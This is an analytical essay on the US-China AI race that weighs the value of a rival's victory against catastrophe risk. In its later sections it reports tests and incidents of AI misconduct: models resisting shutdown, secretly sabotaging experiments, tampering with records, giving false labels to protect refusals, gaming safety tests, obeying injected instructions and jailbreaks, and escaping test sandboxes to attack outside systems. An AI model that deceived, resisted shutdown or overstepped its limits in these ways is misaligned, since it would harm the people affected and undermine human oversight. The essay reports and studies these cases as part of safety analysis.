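Suppose the Party won, kept control of its AI and could never lose power. Someone who judges the future by the total welfare of everyone who will ever live might find this less bad than they expected, though still a great loss.

China treats Uyghurs and Tibetans brutally today. But if the future holds trillions of people, most will never belong to a persecuted minority, partly because the Party may have assimilated the minorities by force. The arithmetic is correct, but many people will find it repellent, because a government scores better if it eliminates the cultures it mistreats. Anyone who values human rights or diversity for their own sake will put v lower.

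Censorship might ease under a government that couldn't be overthrown, since governments police speech largely because they fear losing power. The Chinese Communist Party already interferes less in most people's lives than it did under Mao, perhaps because surveillance and prosperity have made it more secure. But entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, and free speech is worth less if it can't change anything.

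Poverty is not the main thing to fear from a Chinese victory. Central planning has usually failed because planners could not gather and use everything that buyers and sellers know. Superintelligence might be able to do so, and would probably avoid anything like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, which led to a catastrophic famine. However, a far more complicated future economy might still need markets.

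A more serious worry is that moral progress would stop. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, mostly because some people argued against prevailing opinion. Future generations may have to decide how to treat digital minds, which could outnumber humans, and nobody yet knows the right answer. A society that allows open disagreement seems more likely to find it than one with an official ideology. The obstacle is China's political system, not its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy. The West's moral leadership is also easy to exaggerate, because the West has factory farms too, and many people there believe that sinners deserve eternal punishment.

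People under the Party might therefore live fairly well but miss most of what the future could have been. How much this lowers v depends on how good the best futures are. Suppose America would have a 10% chance of reaching an excellent future and China a 2% chance, and each would otherwise reach a merely comfortable one. If an excellent future is twice as good as a comfortable one, v is 0.93. If it is a hundred times as good, v is 0.27. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so we couldn't learn which figure is right by studying Chinese politics.

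### Whether abundance would make the winner less important

Scott Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, doubts that it would matter much whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg controlled a superintelligence. Nobody "won" electricity or cars in a way that let them rule the world, so he thinks an AI race is worth worrying about only if AI causes a singularity, which would pack thousands of years of progress into a few. After that, he thinks, there would be so much of everything that today's disputes over how to divide it would no longer seem important. He thinks Xi put Uyghurs in camps for fear of a revolt, and nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a singularity.

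A ruler would only need to be decent enough not to ruin the future, and to take good advice. Alexander admits that a lot depends on the ruler not being a sadist, but he thinks all three men would meet that standard. Some political questions would remain, such as who gets the nearest stars and when people may have children. He would accept China's National People's Congress, the US Constitution or Meta's corporate charter settling them, and he doesn't think getting one rather than another is worth any loss in the chance of survival. This implies that v is very close to 1.

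But abundance would remove only the cruelty that comes from scarcity or fear. A ruler may also want to impose an ideology, punish old enemies or be worshipped, and unlimited power would make all of this easier. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either, since many people in rich countries have far more than they need and give little of it to strangers.

The questions that Alexander would leave to ordinary politics, such as how many minds should exist and what others may do to them, could also matter more than everything governments decide today. And abundance may come slowly. If it arrived thirty years after the victory, the new rulers would have immense power and plenty of reasons to fear a revolt until then.

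### Who would rule after an American victory

An American victory would not necessarily be a victory for democracy, since a president, a general or a chief executive might be able to use AI without many other people's consent. Amodei ranks democracies second on his list of possible abusers of AI and worries that too few people would have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He also thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution. Nobody could listen to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties.

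Amodei's list also includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. They lack the legitimacy of a state, and much of what they would have to do to seize power is illegal, but some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Even without a coup, a few people could become so rich that other citizens lose their influence. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP. Amodei puts Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion, already a larger share, and expects AI to create fortunes well into the trillions.

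Democracy may also depend on governments needing their citizens. Robert Wiblin interviewed the researcher David Duvenaud about the idea that democracy is "a brief historical blip" that will end when AI can do all human work. Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. English kings, who had once held absolute power, became figureheads. If voters lose their power in a similar way, winning the race will not save American democracy, even if nobody tries to overthrow it.

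Carlsmith supports serious efforts to slow AI down, but he is particularly worried about one country or coalition, even a democratic one, enforcing restraint through military dominance. The enforcers would also hold the most powerful AI, and no neutral body would be strong enough to check them.

America still has elections, independent courts, rival AI companies and a free press, which make it harder to seize power. In China, one party already controls the army, the courts and the press, so its leaders wouldn't need to seize power. Tyranny is therefore more likely after a Chinese victory, though not certain, and it could also follow an American one. American safeguards would probably be weakest in a secret national project run by the president, which a race might produce.

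### Tyranny compared with extinction

A permanent tyranny could be nearly as bad as extinction, or worse, depending on who ruled. Davidson (2025) warns in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that anyone who used AI to seize the world would probably be more self-obsessed and ruthless than most people. Such a person might hurt others out of sadism or revenge. He adds that some rulers might behave better once they were secure, since people often do bad things as a means to an end, and an all-powerful ruler would have less need to do so.

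In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objects that almost nothing is as bad as extinction, because a tyranny might still change for the better. This is a good reason to prefer an ordinary dictatorship to extinction, but a much weaker one if the dictatorship can lock itself in permanently. Another reader argues that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their help, and thinks that without this need Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first reader replies that most human desires are about other people, so even a tyrant who wanted everyone to cower would need to keep some people alive.

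Well over a billion people live under autocratic governments today, and few of them would rather be dead. By that standard, the most likely outcome of a Chinese victory would be much better than extinction. The average value of a Chinese victory could still be low, because a small chance of a monstrous ruler can outweigh everything else. Suppose Chinese rule had a 95% chance of being 0.7 times as good as a free American order, and a 5% chance of causing suffering ten times as bad as that order would be good. Its average value would be about 0.17. If an American victory had a 1% chance of the same horror and otherwise led to the free order, its average would be 0.89, and v would be about 0.19. Nobody can estimate such chances with confidence, and people disagree about how much happiness would make up for extreme suffering.

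The next table leaves out such horrors and gives every permanent tyranny the same value, on a scale where a free society is 1 and catastrophe is 0. It shows v if a Chinese victory has a 90% chance of ending in permanent tyranny.

| Value of a tyranny | v if America has a 10% chance of tyranny after winning | v if the chance is 25% | v if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
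| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

A person's view of tyranny usually affects v more than their view of American politics. If tyranny is worse than extinction, with a value of −0.5 for example, then an American victory is also worse than extinction once the chance of tyranny at home exceeds two-thirds. Someone who believed this should hope that neither country wins.

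Carlsmith doubts that the possibility of extinction makes it safe to ignore permanent authoritarianism. The table supports him when the value assigned to tyranny is low, but when that value is high, avoiding catastrophe matters much more than who wins.

### Whether misaligned AI would leave nothing of value

Catastrophe counts as 0 in all these calculations, whether AI kills everyone or takes control and lets people live. These outcomes are very different, and even an AI that replaced humanity might create something worthwhile.

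Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, while developers try to reward AI for being honest and kind, and can watch its behaviour much more closely. An AI that seized power would clearly not have learned to obey, but it might have learned some of the other values its makers wanted. Davidson calls this a rough research note and gives a strong reason to doubt it, which is that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. Critics on LessWrong add that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, and that an AI takeover would be much more likely than a human one to end in extinction.

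Davidson compares AI with a person who seizes control of the world, not with an ordinary government. His view therefore doesn't imply that misaligned AI would be better than either country winning and keeping control of its AI, unless winning would put such a person in charge.

Let m be the value of a world that misaligned AI controls, with extinction at 0 and a controlled victory for one's own side at 1. If m is the average value of losing control, the earlier formulas still work after replacing v with

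(v − m)/(1 − m).

If v is 0.8 and m is 0.3, the adjusted v is about 0.71. Against a rival with a 50% risk of losing control, the highest acceptable risk from one's own side rises from 60% to about 64%. If v is 0.2 and m is 0.3, the adjusted v is negative, so someone with these values should hope that a victorious rival loses control of its AI. However, m is almost entirely a guess, and someone who cares mainly about people alive today would keep m at 0 for any AI that killed those people.

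### What could change a person's v

Several of the questions behind v are empirical. They include whether AI would let rulers do without human helpers, whether a winner could dominate other countries, how long its order would last, and how the Party would behave if it had nothing to fear. Evidence about present systems can help a little. A reasonable person should raise their v if the Party loosened censorship as its surveillance improved, and lower it if Chinese AI helped foreign dictators crush their opponents. If research showed that AI systems can't keep fixed goals for long, lock-in would seem less likely, and people who care about the distant future should raise their v.

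Events in America also affect v. If a president used AI to spy on political opponents or ignored an election result, an American victory would be worth less, and v would rise even if nothing had changed in China. Strong legal limits on the government's use of AI would make an American victory worth more and so lower v.

Other claims are moral, and neither evidence about China nor better forecasts can settle them. People have to decide whether freedom matters for its own sake, how much to care about distant generations, how to weigh extreme suffering, and whether the happiness of digital minds counts. A good argument may change someone's mind about these questions.

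A v from about 0.3 to 0.9 seems defensible. A much lower value would require expecting permanent rule that is close to worthless for most people, taking seriously the chance of a monstrous ruler, or thinking that China would give up a vastly better future. Someone could justify a much higher value only if they trusted in abundance, doubted that any victory would last, or thought America nearly as likely as China to end in tyranny. This range is too wide to settle whether a much more dangerous American victory would be preferable.

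### The same argument in Beijing

A Chinese official could make the argument for a low v with the countries swapped. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he suggests that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. In his earlier essay, he hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Party leaders regard that collapse as a disaster to avoid, so an American victory might be worth almost nothing to them, even if humans kept control of the AI.

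In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Aschenbrenner proposes that once America is clearly going to win, it should promise to stay out of China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt the promise, since nothing could force a victorious America to keep it.

The Party's interests differ from those of the Chinese people, who can't vote it out. Some Chinese citizens might welcome a freer government, while others might fear chaos or foreign domination. But the Party's leaders decide whether China races, so their v is the one that limits American precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

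Suppose each government puts v at 0.2 for the other's victory and thinks the other would have a 50% chance of losing control. Each would prefer to win as long as its own risk of losing control was below 90%. American officials may have better grounds for their figure, because their citizens can replace them and Chinese citizens can't replace the Party, but that wouldn't make Chinese officials any less willing to take the risk.

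### Countries that cannot win

Most people live outside the United States and China and have no vote on how much risk the two countries take. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would endanger Indians, Brazilians and Nigerians as much as the people who built it. Other countries would also have little protection from a winner that kept control of its AI. Amodei compares a country fighting an opponent with far better AI to mice fighting humans.

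For these people, both victories may be worth less than 1. An Indian might assign 1 to a world in which her country has a real say, 0.6 to a controlled American victory and 0.5 to a controlled Chinese one. If both sides have a 30% risk of catastrophe, replacing a certain Chinese victory with a certain American one is worth 0.07 to her. Cutting both sides' risk to 10% is worth 0.11, with each side still equally likely to win. She should therefore care more about making both sides careful than about which one wins.

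Some countries could bargain for influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, points out that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. It recommends a coalition of democracies that would pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains. Members could ask for a say in safety decisions in return for what they supplied. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, would have strong leverage. A poor country with no data centres would have very little to offer, and a country with an autocratic government would be left out of the coalition, though its people would face the same danger.

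## Whether American and Chinese systems are similarly dangerous

niplav made China twice as likely as America to cause a catastrophe, mainly because alignment had attracted less discussion there. By late 2026 there was better evidence to go on. Researchers had put American and Chinese models through the same tests, and agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

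If America is one's own side, p_A is the chance that America would cause a catastrophe after winning, and p_B is the chance that China would. Many published tests instead measure how readily a model helps criminals or how easily an outsider can take over an agent. A model that does whatever anyone asks is bad at refusing, which is almost the opposite of pursuing its own aims.

### Misuse and hijacking

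The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. Part of the comparison measured hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in an email, website or other material that an agent will read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

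The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. In CAISI's announcement, the commerce secretary boasted that "American AI dominates". That is a good reason to want results from other testers, but the gap is too large for presentation to explain.

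Some of the gap had closed by the following summer, at least for one developer. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on this Chinese model. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

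CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it used the American models through cloud services, with the developers' extra filters switched on. The comparison may be unfair to Z.ai, which may also have filters on its own service. It is still a fair test of the model, because any criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it the same way CAISI did.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had a similar weakness. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

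These results suggest that Chinese developers have put less work into safeguards. They may also have put less into alignment, but the tests don't show this. A developer with poor filters could still build a system that obeys its maker. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Party narratives as American models. This finding is relevant to v, not to the risk of catastrophe.

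### Misalignment

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested American and Chinese models in the same invented workplaces. The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and one of the five authors is at UK AISI. An AI auditor ran two of the scenarios 20 times each with every model, and another model judged what happened.

In one scenario, an AI company is about to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent running the experiment has already objected, and its manager has overruled it. In the other, a founder who is closing his company asks the agent to clean up a file that shows a suspicious payment to himself.

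In a separate test, researchers asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an order on ethical grounds. The prompt included a warning that the developer would use accurate labels to train such refusals away. Each model did the task 90 times.

| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Openly changed it without permission | Tampered with company records | Gave a false label |
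|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (US) | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 (China) | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

A model's country of origin explains very little in these results. The only model that often sabotaged the experiment in secret was American, and so were the models that gave the most false labels. The Chinese models look worst on tampering with records, but Grok 4.3, from the American company xAI, did that in 19 of 20 runs. The tampering scenario also mostly measures whether a model obeys a dishonest user, so it should be counted as evidence about misuse.

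Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank models. They were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they hadn't found a situation in which a given model fails. The labelling test used refusals by Claude on subjects that Claude models prioritise, which probably inflated those models' score. The samples are also very small. With 20 runs, a result of 8 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 61%.

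Other comparisons have also found similar behavior in American and Chinese models. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, for which Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, describes an experiment in which agents bid for simulated contracts after learning what their product could do. Alibaba's and Moonshot's models each made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and DeepSeek's did so in 84%. Their deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points once they could learn from earlier rounds. The American models in the experiment gave similar results.

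Developers in the same country differ widely. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an automated audit, found that Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. (Anthropic was evaluating its own model, though it used judges from three companies.) *Not a Monolith* (2026) tested models in games where they could cooperate or act aggressively. Aggressive play prevailed 1% to 9% of the time for the Chinese developers and 2% to 14% for the Western ones, averaging 5% for both. Games are a poor guide to catastrophe, but these results cast doubt on treating "Chinese AI" as a single category.

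Chinese groups have begun to publish critical tests of their own. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Beijing-based Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun found it safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 models in several respects, but said it often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

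A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and this problem affects every comparison based on safety tests. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly American levels within months. A newer Chinese model could therefore score better than an older one without being any safer.

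Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour look worse, because a model may treat an obviously fictional situation as a game. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, more than any other model, and it also behaved the worst. It acted secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. UK AISI has built a more realistic simulation in which models suspect a test much less often, but nobody can yet be sure what a model has noticed and not mentioned.

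### What developers publish and what the law requires

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered hacking, biological risks and loss of control.

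The 3.6% figure is less damning than it sounds, because the nine companies released 857 models, about 95 each, and most of those can't have been flagship products. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison, and companies may test in private. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed safety reports for some of their major models, while no Chinese company has published a full equivalent.

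Chinese institutions study these dangers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it assessed belonged in its "yellow zone", the middle of three levels, for biological and chemical risks. When Z.ai found in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was very good at discovering and exploiting security flaws, it said it would delay publishing the model for two weeks to test it further, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

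The policy analyst Alex Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, says that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws its model had found and said future findings would appear in state databases. Rules on disclosing such flaws leave companies little choice, so outsiders can't always tell whether a developer is being secretive or following the rules.

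Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't require them to tell the public. An official framework from September 2026 lists dangers such as AI agents deceiving their evaluators, but SemiAnalysis says the framework imposes no duties linked to a model's capability. China's binding rules mostly cover AI applications and their effects on users.

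The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose incidents publicly either, and Colville says American laboratories largely regulate themselves. The Chinese state probably has more power than the American government to make a developer stop, if it hears of the problem and wants to act. American developers face more pressure from journalists and their own employees. It is hard to say whether that power or that pressure would do more to prevent a catastrophe, since neither country requires developers to prove publicly that they can control a more capable system before building it.

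China, like America, has both official concern about superintelligence and companies that want to build it. In September 2026, Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety, wrote in a newspaper for Party officials that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that superintelligence is the company's goal.

### The American incidents of 2026

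In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test in isolation attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

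OpenAI blamed much of this on reward hacking, which means finding an unintended way to score well instead of doing the task. The best-known example is from 2016, when researchers including Amodei trained an AI to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, as the Anadolu Agency reported. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

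Something similar happened during UK AISI's own hacking tests in July. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol invented online identities and tried to persuade real developers to approve malicious code, according to the trade news site Forkast. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their abilities, and no real-world harm resulted.

As far as anyone knows, none of these agents was seeking power or trying to escape for good. The incidents are worrying because fairly ordinary mistakes were enough for developers to lose control of systems much weaker than a superintelligence. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack until about a week after it ended, four days after the victim had made it public. It later paused some of its training. With a superintelligence, a developer might not have a week to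 work out what had happened.

### Why the leader may have more incidents

Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself or evaded shutdown. This may not mean that American developers are more dangerous, because the number of incidents people hear about depends on how often somebody tells the public, as well as how often agents try to break out and how often they succeed.

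American and Chinese systems could be equally misaligned and still have very different public records of incidents. Suppose, using made-up figures, that American and Chinese agents each try to break out 100 times a year. If 10% of the American agents' attempts succeed and 1% of the less capable Chinese agents' attempts do, there will be ten American incidents and one Chinese incident. If American companies disclose half of their incidents and Chinese companies disclose a tenth, the public will hear about five American incidents and probably no Chinese ones.

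There is good evidence that American and Chinese systems differ in capability. UK AISI and CAISI gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software. It never gained control of the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told Reuters that Chinese models show the same warning signs as American ones "in less capable systems". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said Chinese developers might have to advance further before they encountered such cases.

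Developers of Chinese AI agents have reported dangerous behavior. DeepSeek has written that agents in training looked for answers outside their test environment, tried to forge official instructions and brought down internal systems. Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it connected to an outside computer without instructions and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it.

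There is some evidence that disclosure differs too. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but did not mention that the model would leave its test environment to look for answers. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in a badly configured environment in August, the model went straight to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The public first learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and Colville doubts that victims in China would be as free to speak.

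Neither explanation fully excuses the American developers, who made mistakes in setting up their tests. However, the gap in capability is weak evidence about p_B, because p_B applies only if China has won the race, and by then its systems would be at least as capable as America's. If Chinese agents have stayed contained because they are weaker, they will not stay contained for long.

### Failing in the same way

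American and Chinese developers train their models by broadly similar methods, and developers that are behind also copy the leaders through distillation. If these methods have a flaw that becomes dangerous only in a superintelligence, it could affect whichever side wins.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that current methods can't control a superintelligence, in which case whoever builds one causes a catastrophe. Suppose also that if the methods can work, American developers still have a 10% chance of failing through carelessness and Chinese developers a 20% chance. Then p_A is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%, and p_B is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%. The total risk is only six percentage points higher with Chinese developers, even though they are twice as likely to fail through carelessness. Someone who wants America to win for the sake of safety would gain little from a win, and would do much better to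 reduce the 40%.

A shared flaw also matters if both countries build superintelligence and neither can stop the other. With these figures, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 57%, compared with 74% if the two risks were the same size but independent. A second project adds less danger when it would fail for the same reason as the first, which helps the case for joining a race. But the chance that both systems fail is 41%, compared with 24% if the risks were independent, so neither country could rely on the other's AI to contain an escape.

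Reward hacking is the clearest example of a shared flaw. American and Chinese laboratories both report agents that cheat to raise their scores, and a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team calls this "an inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. Fangcun's chief executive says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that the problems his company found are common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 models, including American and Chinese ones, in 1,396 scenarios. No model did anything risky in 577 of them, which hints that models from different developers tend to behave riskily in the same situations.

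The overlap is far from complete. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted secretly in 11 of 20 runs, while the other models almost never did. If some developers avoid a failure that others suffer, careful choices can make a difference, and it matters which developer builds superintelligence. But Google and Anthropic are both American, so this is a reason to care more about which company builds it than which country does.

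None of these studies shows whether superintelligent systems would fail together. Two models may cheat in similar ways today because they have similar training, but respond quite differently to a much better method of control. Models that look different in tests could also share a flaw that nobody has found.

### Models that anyone can download

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models. American developers keep the weights of their best models private, although OpenAI has published weights for a model called gpt-oss.

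A user who has the weights can remove the safeguards. The developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers the model is dangerous, so it has to find every danger in two weeks of testing before release. Suppose 100 organisations run the same dangerous model and each has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is 63%.

Publishing weights also has advantages. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai for access, and outside researchers can look inside an open model for problems that its developer missed or chose not to disclose. This scrutiny partly makes up for the shortage of published Chinese safety reports. Publishing weights also spreads power, which makes it harder for one government or company to use AI to rule everyone else.

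A country that thought superintelligence would decide the future would probably not give it away, so developers may stop publishing weights before the end of the race. If they didn't, p_B would have to include the risk of mistakes by everyone who downloaded the system. Open models matter more before that point because they give other countries and companies a place to start, so persuading the two leading governments to stop development might not be enough.

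### Comparing p_A and p_B

These tests don't support a large difference between p_A and p_B. Chinese models have generally had weaker safeguards against misuse, and outsiders know less about how Chinese developers work. American developers publish more, but they have also had the worst known incidents. In direct comparisons, misaligned behaviour varies more between companies than between countries.

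It seems reasonable to start by treating the two risks as similar and to be very unsure about both. One could put China's somewhat higher because outsiders might learn about a problem too late to help, but doubling it, as niplav did, needs stronger evidence than is now available. Someone who thinks American companies would be under more pressure to hurry could just as reasonably put America's higher.

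No existing test measures either risk, because the tested models aren't superintelligent and the tests count bad behaviour in situations designed to provoke it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that people easily misread such results. Even if a model behaves well in all 20 runs of a scenario, its true rate of misbehaviour in that scenario could still be as high as about 16%, and a superintelligence might need to misbehave only once to cause a disaster.

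The risks also depend on things outside the model, such as how much time the winner had, whether its managers listened to warnings and whether its government would let it stop. A careful developer could become a dangerous one in the last months of a close race, and no test of its current products would show this.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on v. If both risks are around 50%, someone with a v of 0.8 needs only a rough belief that they are similar to prefer an American victory. Someone with a v of 0.99 could not determine which side to hope for from any available evidence.

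## How large the American lead is and how much delay it can buy

Even if American and Chinese developers are equally likely to lose control of a superintelligence, a longer lead could make a catastrophe less likely. Developers who are well ahead can stop when they find a problem, fix it and still finish first. This is the strongest form of the safety argument for wanting one side ahead. How much a lead helps depends on how many months it lasts and what researchers could do in that time.

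### Burning a lead

Carlsmith says a developer is "burning a lead" when it slows down alone, while ahead, and spends the time on safety until its rival catches up. A developer that keeps slowing after that point is dropping out of the race. One cautious developer can burn a lead without a treaty, inspections or trust. Doing so also avoids creating an international authority powerful enough to restrain everyone, a prospect Carlsmith fears. But the time gained for safety can't exceed the lead.

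Amodei applies the same limit to countries. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. They could use up the lead gradually. If American progress ran at half speed while China's continued unchanged, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, and at three-quarters speed it would last 28. Either way, America would reach each new level of capability at most seven months later than at full speed.

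Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers from such weak models, but that current models offer an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He would gain the extra time by widening the American lead and seeking an agreement with China.

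Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that stricter chip controls and action against distillation could widen the American lead to 12–24 months by 2028. It also warns that governments would be reluctant to regulate AI companies during a neck-and-neck race.

According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, much cheaper Chinese models threaten to take market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its argument against measurements by people who don't sell AI models.

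### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that from 2023 to late 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American. Newer estimates are similar. Almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months.

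These figures are less precise than they sound. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 145, with a plausible range from about 143 to 147. It also reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range covers more than three months of progress. Developers also release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the size of the gap depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it or below it, and recommends fitting smooth trends to both countries' scores instead.

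Most published gaps measure how long ago America had what China has now. Someone planning a pause needs to know how long China would take to reach what America has now, which may be different. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have been about four months behind the best private ones, but eight points below them. At 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if the leaders have recently sped up. (This is a comparison of open and private models, not of countries, although many of the strongest open models are Chinese.)

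Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead. The newsletter ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their most capable models for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out. Its analysis adds two months for this, which puts the American lead at about nine months. The two months are a personal estimate that outsiders have no good way to check.

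Others think the lead is almost gone. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports that a Stanford study found China had nearly closed the performance gap, and that China was ahead in patents, publications and industrial robots. But a small gap in scores can still take months to close, and a country can install many robots without having the best AI model. The seven-month estimate is therefore a better guide to how long America could pause, though it is too uncertain to plan a pause to the month.

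### How China keeps up

America's advantage in compute is much larger than its lead in models would suggest. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put America about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch measured. That agreement is encouraging, but little evidence supports the distillation figure.

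CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, explains that distillation lets Chinese developers use an American model's answers at each stage of training to improve faster than they could alone. Once one company has done this, others can distill its model. The American company's computers also produce the training data, which frees the Chinese developers' scarce chips for other uses.

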